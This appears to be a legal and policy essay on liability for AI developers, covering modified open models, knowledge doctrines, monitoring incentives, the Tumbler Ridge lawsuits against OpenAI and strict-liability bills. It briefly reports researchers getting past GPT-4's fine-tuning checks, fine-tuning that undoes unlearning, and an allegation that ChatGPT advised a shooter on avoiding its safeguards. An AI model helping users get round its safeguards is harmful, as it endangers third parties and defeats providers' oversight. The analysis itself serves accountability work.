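| Duty on the original developer | Model behind an API | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether modifications could make it dangerous | Possible | Possible before release |
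| Leave a safety margin for likely modifications | Possible | Possible before release |
| Tell others about its abilities and limits | Possible | Possible |
| Vet people who want to modify it | Possible | Only the first recipients |
| Watch fine-tuning and cut off offenders | Possible, but covert training can escape notice | Not possible |
| Limit the amount of fine-tuning | Possible | Not possible |
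| Forbid dangerous modifications in the licence | Can end the customer's access | Can sue, if it can find the person |

Covert training is a problem for closed models too. Researchers got past OpenAI's checks on training data and fine-tuned GPT-4 through the company's API to act on harmful instructions.

If the duties fell on downstream developers, they might have to register, update the model's documentation, test their version, restore lost safeguards and report incidents. The regulator could then act directly against a company that had made a model dangerous. The main objection is that there are thousands of downstream developers, many of them small firms that would find compliance expensive. Some also can't see enough of the original model to find its problems. This is less of an obstacle with open models, because a firm that holds the weights can examine them and may be better able to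 fix what it broke than a firm that fine-tuned through an API. Downstream duties therefore suit open models fairly well when a company modifies them, but hardly at all when an anonymous hobbyist does.

Tort law doesn't require anyone to list dangerous modifications in advance, and it puts no burden on developers who do no harm. But victims have to show that somebody was careless and that the carelessness hurt them, and the developers have most of the evidence. Courts also develop the law slowly. Official guidance is quicker to write, but thousands of small developers may never read it.

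Williams and colleagues would start with guidance and rules for original developers, and would add duties for downstream developers only if enough harm came from modified models. The duties would cover only those who modified a regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reason to think the result might be unacceptably dangerous. These developers would have to register and show that the risk was acceptable.

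This is a sensible order, but it depends on evidence that nobody is collecting properly. Incident reports don't mention whether anyone modified the model, so a government that waits for proof of harm from modified models could wait a long time. Williams and colleagues mention in passing that governments could encourage hosting sites to adopt guidance for the developers who use them. Hosting sites probably deserve more attention, since they can see modified versions appear and take them down.

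### Whether the releaser should answer

Critics of open release argue that a developer who publishes a model's weights chooses to give up the ability to see and control how the model is used, and so is responsible for the foreseeable results. Schuett and colleagues give three reasons for concern: users can remove the safeguards, the developer can't reverse the release, and it can't keep the model from particular people, such as terrorists or authoritarian governments. The first problem has proved particularly hard to fix. Developers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can undo this. A developer who knows this should expect somebody to remove the safeguards.

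Defenders of open models reply that openness has large public benefits and that the people who misuse a model should answer for what they do. Schuett and colleagues accept that open models help researchers, let outsiders check a developer's claims and keep a few companies from controlling AI. Open models also offer the best answer to the privacy problem, because a hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone. If developers had to answer for everything that strangers did with their models, few would release them openly. We would then depend on closed providers, who can monitor how their models are used but don't always do so, as with Anthropic's unread test logs.

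Defenders can also point out that a new release adds little danger if people can already download something just as good. This argument is strong for most releases, but not for a model well ahead of the other open ones. Schuett and colleagues advised developers of open models not to release anything more capable than all existing models. Because the best open models trail the best closed ones, a developer could follow that advice and still give everyone abilities that no downloadable model had before. It would be better to compare a new model with what people can already download.

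I think both sides are partly right, because they are talking about different decisions. The person who strips out a model's safeguards to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud, but the developer is still responsible for having released the model, given what it knew or could have found out at the time. The fraudster is often impossible to find, which makes it tempting to blame the developer for everything.

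The developer of a new image model knows from earlier models that some users will try to make abuse images, even if it doesn't know which ones. It is fair to ask a developer what its model could do with the safeguards removed, whether it considered offering an API instead, and what it left out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues report that filtering out dangerous material before training may resist tampering better than trying to remove the knowledge afterwards, though filtering seems to work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text.

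## What the law treats a provider as knowing

In law, what a developer knew is a separate question from what it could have found out. A provider that never looks at its customers' traffic can truthfully say that it didn't know what they were doing, but it may find it much harder to explain why it didn't look.

Suppose a customer uses a model to write thousands of fake invoices. The provider could be in any of four positions:

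| | Meaning | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | The provider is aware of the fact | An employee has read the invoices and realised that they are fake |
| Wilful blindness | It believes the fact is probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it | A manager suspects the customer and tells staff not to open its logs |
| Constructive knowledge | It doesn't know, but a reasonable company in its position would | Victims have complained by email, and nobody has read the emails |
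| Duty to find out | The law requires it to look, even without a reason for suspicion | The law requires a system for detecting fraud, and the provider has none |

The kind of knowledge required depends on the claim. American courts generally require actual knowledge or wilful blindness before they hold a company liable for helping someone else commit a wrong. A person who sues for negligence can rely on constructive knowledge. A regulator can sometimes penalise a company just for failing to look.

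### Choosing not to know

The leading American case on wilful blindness concerned a deep fryer with a cool exterior, patented by the French company SEB. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong subsidiary of Global-Tech, bought one in Hong Kong that had no American patent markings and copied it for an American customer. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check for conflicting patents but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's fryer, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent.

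In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that Pentalpha's wilful blindness counted as knowledge. A company is wilfully blind only if it believes that a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. Recklessness and negligence are not enough. The need for deliberate steps arguably makes this test stricter than export control's definition of knowledge, which can cover conscious disregard of known facts.

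A model provider would probably meet both conditions if its fraud filter kept flagging a profitable customer and a manager switched the filter off for that account. A provider that offers zero data retention to banks and law firms would not normally meet them, because it has an ordinary commercial reason to do so. A provider that never built a filter would probably not meet them either, since it has no particular belief about any customer. The doctrine therefore does little about a provider that arranged its business so that it would never suspect anything.

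Justice Clarence Thomas raised a similar problem in the 2023 oral argument in *Twitter v. Taamneh*, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. He imagined lending a gun to a friend who was a mugger and a murderer, "not wanting to know" what the friend would do with it. Twitter's lawyer thought this would not be aiding and abetting, because the lender must be generally aware of assisting something unlawful. That seems generous to the lender, who knew the friend's history. A provider usually has no such history when it opens an account for a stranger with a credit card.

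### Knowing that some customers break the law

Every large provider knows that some of its customers are criminals, and several publish reports about them. The Supreme Court has twice considered whether this sort of knowledge makes a supplier liable.

*Taamneh* arose from an Islamic State (ISIS) attack that killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an American anti-terrorism law, arguing that the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting on their platforms and had done too little about it. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. According to Justia's summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the claim rested mainly on "passive nonfeasance", or failure to act. The plaintiffs had identified no duty to cut off customers discovered to be using the service for illicit ends.

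A supplier that knows more about its customers might be more likely to be held liable. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism* suggests that courts might treat banks differently from platforms, because banks may know more about their customers than platforms know about their users. A model provider that has checked a customer's passport and reviewed its conversations looks more like a bank than a platform in this respect.

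The Court went further in March 2026. Record companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, for continuing to serve subscribers who pirated music, and a jury had awarded them about $1 billion. Cox had received more than 160,000 notices of infringement, according to Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, so it had information about particular accounts.

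The Court sided with Cox. *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (Crouch, 2026) explains that an internet provider is not liable for its users' infringement just because it knows about the infringement and keeps serving them. The provider is liable only if it encouraged the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Justices Sotomayor and Jackson rejected the majority's reasoning. Sotomayor objected that internet providers could now sell connections to every infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement", according to Bloomberg Law's *Cox Wins US Court Ruling Curbing Music Copyright Suits*.

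The law firm Knobbe Martens writes in *The Supreme Court Reins in ISP Copyright Liability* that the decision may matter for generative AI. A provider could argue that its model, like an internet connection, has many lawful uses, so knowing about a customer's piracy doesn't make the provider liable.

That argument is weaker for a model provider than for an internet provider. Cox carried files that other people had made, whereas a model composes its answer for the person asking. If the answer explains how to build a bomb, the explanation came from the model provider's own product, so the provider has done more than fail to disconnect a customer. *Cox* was a copyright case and *Taamneh* concerned aiding terrorism, so neither settles what a model provider owes under ordinary negligence law.

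### From "should have known" to "must look"

A company can be liable for negligence even if it didn't know about the danger. The tugboat owners who lost their case in 1932 didn't know that a storm was coming, but they would have learned of it with working radios. By the same reasoning, a provider that ran no classifiers might struggle in court now that several of its rivals run them.

The victim must also show that the company owed them a duty of care, and courts are often reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's crime. Courts assess constructive knowledge, or what the company should have known, after somebody has been hurt, when the warning signs look clearer than they did at the time.

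Opioid wholesalers have a more definite obligation. Since 1971, American regulations have required companies that distribute controlled drugs to run a system for identifying suspicious orders and to report those orders to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Suspicious orders include those that are unusually large or frequent, or that depart substantially from a pharmacy's normal pattern. The duty applies to the orders a wholesaler receives, even though it can't see what patients do with the pills.

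Masters Pharmaceutical, an Ohio wholesaler, had a computer program that held orders for investigation if they met its criteria for suspicion. The DEA found that staff often released held orders without a proper investigation, and sometimes reduced or deleted an order so it no longer set off the program. Masters reported very few of the held orders, and the DEA revoked its registration. In *Masters Pharmaceutical v. DEA* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the revocation, ruling that Masters had to report any order that met the criteria unless an investigation removed the suspicion.

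Under an equivalent rule, a model provider would need a working detection system before anything went wrong, and it couldn't leave alerts unread. If its software flagged a customer for apparent malware development, staff would have to either clear the customer or report it. A provider that had logs but no one to read them would be in breach, even if it could prove that nobody knew what the logs contained.

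Pharmacies are easier to monitor than model users would be, because they hold licences, order repeatedly from a limited catalogue, and have a size and location against which a wholesaler can judge an order. Even so, the opioid epidemic happened while the rule was in force. In 2022 the three largest distributors finalised a settlement of up to $21 billion over their part in it, without admitting wrongdoing. A duty to monitor evidently has little effect if nobody checks whether companies comply.

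### Why it can pay not to look

Two early American cases show how an online service could increase its risk of liability by screening what its users posted. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter on its service, because it neither knew nor had reason to know what was in it. In 1995 another court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it screened them for offensive material.

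The same problem could arise for AI. Take a provider with 100 harmful customers, each of whom will cause $1 million of damage. Monitoring would cost $2 million. It would find 80 of those customers and stop 70 in time, while 10 would cause damage before even a careful provider could act. With these invented numbers, the provider's costs would be:

| Rule | If it doesn't look | If it looks |
|---|---|---|
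| It pays for damage by customers it knew about | $0 | $12 million |
| The same, but it is protected if it monitors in good faith | $0 | $2 million |
| It pays for damage that reasonable monitoring would have prevented | $70 million | $2 million |

Monitoring prevents $70 million of damage in every case, but if liability depends only on actual knowledge, the provider that monitors is $12 million worse off. Good-faith protection removes most of that penalty, though not monitoring still costs the provider slightly less. The provider has a financial reason to monitor only under the last rule.

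Real providers have other reasons to monitor use. Javadi and colleagues thought reputation would be an important one, since no company wants its brand attached to a scandalous application. Providers also want to stop people from stealing their models. These motives probably explain much of the monitoring that already happens, but they are weakest for harms that journalists are unlikely to trace to the provider.

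European law has only partly dealt with the problem. The immunity that might tempt a provider to "play dumb" comes from a directive adopted in 2000, which protects companies that unknowingly host other people's unlawful material. Javadi and colleagues were unsure whether AI services qualified, because the protection was meant for passive, technical storage, and classifying a face or making a prediction is much more active. They also worried that a service that did qualify might lose the protection by monitoring its customers.

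The EU's highest court removed some of that worry in 2021, when it held that YouTube did not lose its protection merely by using technology to detect infringing videos. Under a similar rule in the EU's Digital Services Act of 2022, hosts do not lose their immunity merely because they investigate voluntarily and in good faith. They must still act on what they find, and the law can also treat them as knowing about content if they receive a sufficiently precise complaint from outside.

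The Digital Services Act also forbids governments to impose a general obligation on hosts to monitor everything they store or to look for illegal activity. The ban doesn't stop a company from monitoring by choice, and it allows specific duties. For example, the EU's explosives rules require online marketplaces to have procedures for detecting suspicious sales. If a model provider is not a host, it can't claim the immunity for hosts or use this ban to resist a monitoring duty.

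A legal duty to monitor could make monitoring easier to reconcile with privacy law. Javadi and colleagues point out that under the GDPR, a provider may need explicit consent before it examines sensitive data, but it can't tell whose consent it needs without examining the data. The GDPR also allows processing that is necessary for a substantial public interest and based on a law with suitable safeguards. A monitoring statute could supply that legal basis, which a provider can't create on its own.

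Congress responded to the *Prodigy* decision in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It protects online services that remove objectionable material in good faith, but it also blocks most lawsuits that treat them as the publisher of what someone else wrote. Courts have applied that protection even to services that knew about the material. Section 230 therefore removed the liability that services had risked by moderating content, along with much of their liability for doing nothing. It probably does not cover a chatbot's own answers, since the user didn't write them.

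The better remedy combines a limited duty to look with protection for providers that carry it out reasonably. A provider would then answer for having no fraud detection, or for ignoring the alarms it received, but not for every fraud that a decent system missed. Protection alone is still useful where legislators can't agree on a duty, although it mainly helps companies that already want to look.

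### What OpenAI saw before Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI did look at the shooter's ChatGPT use in the case that has become the main test of a provider's duty to warn. On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About 25 other people were injured.

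OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI did not contact the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

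Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for recognising banned users who came back, but it discovered this account only after her name became public. It then gave the information to the police.

The letter also said that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria for contacting the police, because a user may be dangerous without mentioning a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would report the June 2025 account. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later wrote to the community that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. These statements are damaging, but they don't prove that OpenAI was negligent in June 2025. American courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later improvement as proof of earlier negligence, partly because allowing it would discourage companies from making improvements.

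Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. Students, teachers and a principal who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints on 2 September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. The September plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew the shooter was planning it and made a "conscious decision" not to warn anyone, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026).

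British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leadership refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the province argues (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). No court has tested these allegations.

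| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the account in June 2025 | OpenAI confirms it |
| OpenAI didn't tell the police before the attack | OpenAI confirms it |
| She got around the ban with a second account | OpenAI confirms it |
| Employees debated whether to call the police | The Wall Street Journal reported it |
| Reviewers recommended a call and leaders refused | British Columbia alleges it |
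| OpenAI knew that she was planning an attack | Plaintiffs allege it; OpenAI says it saw no credible and imminent plan |
| ChatGPT advised her on avoiding its safeguards and on an ammunition device | Mother Jones reported it; OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the chats selectively |
| A call would have prevented the attack | British Columbia alleges that it could have |

The last claim may be the hardest to prove, because the plaintiffs would have to show what the police would probably have done with a report in June 2025, and that their response would still have made a difference in February 2026.

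### OpenAI's answer and the latest rulings

OpenAI first asked the California court to dismiss the victims' claims, arguing that courts in British Columbia were better placed to hear them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It said that the witnesses were there and that the shooting raised questions about local policing, mental-health treatment and gun rules. British Columbia's attorney general replied that the decision not to report had been made in the United States.

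In its motion to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, OpenAI argues that it has no "special duty to warn" like that of a psychotherapist whose patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. This argument became public on 7 December 2026. OpenAI had filed the motion weeks earlier with more of the text blacked out, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI also defends ChatGPT's conduct, saying the chatbot refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI adds that she complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT, said she would switch to another AI model, and then used ChatGPT over 90 percent less.

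Those figures don't settle much, because a model can refuse 1,800 times and still give a dangerous answer the next time. Either side could also use them to argue about what OpenAI knew, because 1,800 refusals are many warning signs, whether or not anyone at the company was counting them.

In the latest ruling, on 3 December, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused OpenAI's request to keep the chats quoted in the court papers under seal. OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. She allowed narrow redactions, including for instructions on making weapons, and left the complete chat logs for a later decision. She also called ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified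 herself as a minor with mental-health problems "a central issue". She has not yet decided whether OpenAI owed the victims a duty.

The psychotherapist comparison comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the student. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. California's highest court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's intended victim. The same court found no duty to warn in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), where a young offender had threatened to kill a child in the neighbourhood, without saying which, and did so within a day of his release.

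If California law applies, these cases give OpenAI a good argument that it had no duty to warn. OpenAI was not treating Van Rootselaar, and no public evidence shows that she named a victim to ChatGPT before the June ban. But courts created the therapist's duty because of what therapists hear and how well they can judge it, and some users now tell a chatbot things they would once have told only a therapist. A court could extend the duty to OpenAI, but it would be making new law.

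The argument is a weaker defense for OpenAI if ChatGPT itself helped the attacker. A person can be liable for carelessly giving an attacker useful advice even without a special relationship with the victim. The plaintiffs may therefore have a stronger case based on what ChatGPT said than on what OpenAI's staff failed to say, provided that the full logs support them and they can connect the advice to the shooting.

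OpenAI has made a different defence in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's reviewers had considered the account, so the company can deny knowing about a plan, but it cannot deny seeing a warning sign.

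Either outcome could create a bad incentive. If OpenAI loses because its employees read the chats, other providers may decide to have fewer people review them. If it wins because no duty exists, a provider can read an alarming conversation and stay silent without having to compensate anyone. A court could avoid the first problem by asking what a reasonable provider would have noticed and done, so that a company wouldn't benefit from having no reviewers. But a court can't easily write detailed rules for calling the police, which is a job for legislators.

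### Whether providers should have to report threats

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host that learns of information suggesting a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety must promptly tell the authorities. This duty doesn't require the host to search for such information. Whether it covers a private chat with a model depends on whether the provider counts as a host.

In Canada, the Tumbler Ridge attack led to demands for something similar. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, urged the government to include chatbots in its planned law on online harms. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reported that the AI minister had asked OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer each one to the RCMP.

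In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the law professor Michael Geist (2026) opposed a broad reporting duty. He warned that low thresholds would expose innocent users to police investigations, and that the same logic would extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online. He would judge a company by its procedures and whether it followed them. He wants companies to publish their criteria for calling the police and how many reports they make each year, and he wants common standards if those criteria prove too strict.

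Geist is right that a low threshold is dangerous. Attackers are so rare that even an accurate system would mostly flag people who would never hurt anyone. A mistaken report to the police is also worse than a mistaken ban, because a novelist who loses an account can appeal, while a frightened teenager who finds armed officers at the door may be in danger.

People may also stop confiding in a service that could report them. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states before and after they introduced duties to warn for therapists, and estimated in 2014 that mandatory duties increased homicides by about 5 percent. One possible explanation is that some dangerous patients avoided treatment or said less in it. This is a single study, and it concerned therapists rather than chatbots, but it is a good reason not to assume that more reporting would reduce deaths.

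Transparency alone would not have been enough at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI says it followed its procedure, and it later decided that the threshold was wrong. Publishing the threshold might have led somebody to object sooner, but few outsiders could have judged it without seeing the cases it excluded.

A narrow duty to report seems justified once a trained person has reviewed the conversation and concluded that there is a serious risk of violence, even if the user has not named a victim or a date. Reports would go to a specialist police contact who could check for other warning signs before sending anyone to a house. The provider would be protected if it reported in good faith. If it decided not to report a borderline case, it would record why, so that a regulator could examine a sample of those decisions. Such a record would have been useful here, because the parties disagree about what the reviewers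 recommended and who overruled them.

A provider could escape this duty by having nobody review conversations, so the law would also have to require providers to look for serious threats. That requirement would be reasonable for a company running a consumer chatbot on its own computers, but a developer could not meet it for a model that somebody has downloaded.

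## Accountability that does not depend on observing the use

The claims over the Tumbler Ridge shooting depend largely on what OpenAI knew about one user. But a court can also make a developer pay for harm regardless of what the developer knew, and a regulator can ask what the developer tested before anyone used the model. Both approaches can work even for models that people download and run where the developer cannot observe them.

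### How liability encourages care

A company that has to pay for harm has a reason to prevent it whenever prevention is cheaper. Learned Hand, the judge who decided the tugboat case of 1932, turned this idea into a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Under his formula, a company is careless if it leaves out a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, meaning the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

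Here is an example with invented numbers. A provider plans to release a model that somebody could use to shut down a hospital network, causing $1 billion of damage. It can choose among these precautions:

| Precautions | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of the attack | Expected harm | Cost plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $20 million | $20 million |
| Testing, and training the model to refuse | $4 million | 1% | $10 million | $14 million |
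| The same, plus filters on requests | $9 million | 0.3% | $3 million | $12 million |
| The same, plus human review day and night | $14 million | 0.2% | $2 million | $16 million |

The filters are worth having, because they add $5 million to the bill and prevent $7 million of expected harm. Human review adds another $5 million and prevents only $1 million. In general, if spending *x* on care leaves a probability *p*(*x*) of a loss *L*, the best choice minimises

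*x* + *p*(*x*)*L*

The provider should keep spending until one more dollar of care prevents only one more dollar of expected harm.

Under a negligence rule, the provider pays damages only if it took less than reasonable care. If the court expects filters, a provider that has them spends $9 million and owes nothing. A provider that only tests its model spends $4 million but faces $10 million in expected damages, so it does better to buy the filters. Under strict liability, the provider pays for the attack however careful it was. The last column of the table shows its costs in that case, and it again buys the filters.

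The two rules lead the provider to take the same care, but the remaining $3 million of expected harm falls on the victims under negligence and on the provider under strict liability. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that this difference affects whether a company carries on the activity at all. If the model earns $11 million a year, its provider makes $2 million under negligence and loses $1 million under strict liability. If those earnings measure all the good the model does, society is better off without it. But users often get far more from a model than they pay for it, and then strict liability could keep a useful model off the market.

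### When courts can't see care, or companies can't pay

The example assumes that a court can tell whether the provider took care. Victims might easily prove that a provider never tested its model, but find it much harder to prove that its filters were switched off for half the year. If they could prove missing filters only 30 percent of the time, a provider that tested its model but skipped the filters would spend $4 million on testing and expect to pay $3 million in damages. That $7 million total is less than the $9 million total with filters, so it would skip them. It would buy filters only if the chance of victims proving they were missing were above one half.

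Under strict liability, nobody has to prove that the developer was careless. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) relies on this argument, calling proof of negligence an impossible burden when the evidence about design, training and safety choices is inside a few companies' laboratories.

Under strict liability, victims must still prove that the model caused the harm. If an attacker destroys someone's network, the victim may not know which model the attacker used, or whether it made any difference. The logs needed to establish this may belong to the provider or a deployer, or may not exist.

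A company also can't pay more than it has. Take a provider worth $600 million, which would go bankrupt after the $1 billion attack:

| Precautions | Its expected cost under strict liability | Its expected cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $12 million |
| Testing and refusal training | $10 million | $10 million |
| The same, plus filters | $10.8 million | $9 million |

Under strict liability, this provider would not buy the filters, because the victims would bear part of the loss. Under negligence, it would buy them, because having them would free it from all liability. So if courts can observe how much care a company took, negligence can work better than strict liability against a company that could not pay full damages. A provider worth $300 million would take no precautions under either rule.

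Legislators can deal with this by requiring insurance, as the United States does for nuclear power plants. An insurer would probably want to inspect the provider's precautions before setting a premium. That would be useful in itself, but the insurer would face the same difficulty as the court in finding out how careful the provider is.

Sometimes the deployer can prevent the harm far more cheaply than the provider can. For example, a bank's assistant might give customers wrong deadlines for disputing payments, costing them $500,000 a year. The provider would have to spend $2 million to learn every bank's rules, while the bank could check the answers against its own rules for $50,000. If only the provider is liable, it will pay the $500,000 and raise its price rather than fix the problem, and the bank will have no reason to check the answers. If the bank is liable, it will spend the $50,000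 to check them.

The provider could offer a discount to banks that check their answers, but it would then have to find out whether they did, which is the same visibility problem. Strict liability for providers is therefore much better suited to harms that providers are best able to prevent, such as a model giving expert help with a biological weapon, than to harms that depend on one deployer's data and procedures.

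### Bills, shields and a directive

American politicians have proposed both stricter liability for developers and protection from it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a July 2026 model bill that any state could adopt. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 federal bill, would classify AI systems as products and let victims and attorneys general sue over harm the systems cause, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026), which OpenAI supported, would instead shield developers. The EU adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024.

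| | Who may have to pay | What victims must show about fault | Harms covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act | Developers of the largest models | Nothing | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, over $1 billion of property damage, or major disruption of critical infrastructure |
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, sometimes deployers | Usually a defect, a missing warning or a broken promise | Harm from AI systems generally |
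| Hawley's plan | Developers and users of agents | Reckless design or reckless deployment | Hacking by AI agents |
| Illinois SB 3444, as introduced | Developers that fail to qualify for the shield | Intent or recklessness, if the developer qualifies | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, through weapons or autonomous crimes |
| EU directive | Manufacturers, including software companies | A defect, but not carelessness | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data |

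Liability under the ARCH Act would depend least on what a provider could see. A developer could not defend itself by showing that its model had acted unexpectedly. Deaths, injuries and damage from a developer's models could be added up over twelve months, so a series of smaller accidents might count. If several large developers had contributed to a model, victims could recover full damages from any one of them, which could then claim shares from the others. Deployers would not be liable under the bill, though people could still sue them under other laws. Developers could not use contracts to shift the cost of damages to deployers.

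Someone who strips a model's safeguards with a little fine-tuning would usually not count as a frontier developer, so the bill would, oddly, hold the original developer liable instead of the person who removed the safeguards. A companion bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026) treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party has substantially altered the model. That exception could let a developer off too easily, since it may have known that anyone could remove the safeguards in an afternoon. A better test would be whether the developer should have expected the alteration.

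The AI LEAD Act deals with alterations more directly. A Senate Judiciary Committee explanation of the bill defines a developer to include anyone who substantially modifies a product, so a company that fine-tunes a model could be liable itself. A deployer can ask the court to drop it from a case if the developer is available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). Otherwise the victim can still sue the deployer. Claims about a defective design are often close to negligence claims, because American courts commonly ask whether the manufacturer could have used a safer design at a reasonable cost. But the test concerns the product, so a manufacturer can be liable without having known who was using it.

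Hawley's plan would require more of victims. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known, serious risk, so a developer that had tested nothing might argue that it knew of none. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, the law professor Paul Ohm said that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies, and encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) also reports that Republicans on the subcommittee mostly stressed the need to keep up with China. In the House, Lori Trahan has drafted a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

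Other senators were negotiating a duty of care. Under one version, the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). This would address the problem of hidden care well, because the company would have to produce the evidence even if nobody had been hurt. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. If the override extended to liability, states could not use the ARCH Act.

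Under the Illinois bill, a developer would qualify for the shield by publishing a safety protocol, following it before release, and publishing a report on its tests. The protocol has to describe the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards, but the bill sets no minimum level of safety. In the hospital example, a provider could promise only testing, avoid spending the $5 million on filters, and owe nothing after the attack. The shield also applies only to very large harms. A careless developer that qualified might have to pay if its model helped somebody kill 99 people with a chemical weapon, but not if the attack killed 100.

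Supporters can say that the shield gives developers certainty and gives the public information that a company might otherwise withhold. A shield makes more sense where someone else is well placed to prevent the harm. According to PYMNTS, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed one in 2025 for AI that licensed professionals use, on condition that the developer publishes a model card (a summary of the model's abilities and limits) and key design specifications. A doctor with that information can check a model's advice before a patient acts on it, but nobody is in a position to check a model's output before a terrorist acts on it.

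The EU's product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it confirms that software is a product. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, taking account of its reasonably foreseeable use. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. These rules help when victims can't see how careful a developer was and when they can't easily prove what caused the harm, while strict liability alone doesn't help with both problems.

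Companies keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but failing to look for it is not enough. The larger gap is that the directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so it would not help the bank customer who misses her deadline or the applicant whom a hiring tool marks down. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made it easier to prove fault in other legal claims about AI.

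### Objections to strict liability

In *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) warns that strict liability might not work, could limit open-source development, and might push AI companies into their customers' markets.

Liability under the ARCH Act might not work because a large enough disaster would bankrupt any company, and a company worth $100 billion has no more to fear from owing $1 trillion than from owing $100 billion. The bill also covers disasters that a large developer could pay for, and even a partial payment is a reason to take care. But the incentive is weakest for the worst disasters, which the bill is mainly meant to address. Rules that apply before release are probably more important for those.

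Open models are a harder case, partly because users can download them and remove any filters. In the hospital example, the developer's best remaining option is testing, which leaves $10 million of expected harm a year instead of $3 million. The developer may also earn little from the model, since the hospitals and researchers who benefit from it pay nothing. Strict liability would make the developer pay for the harm without compensating it for those benefits.

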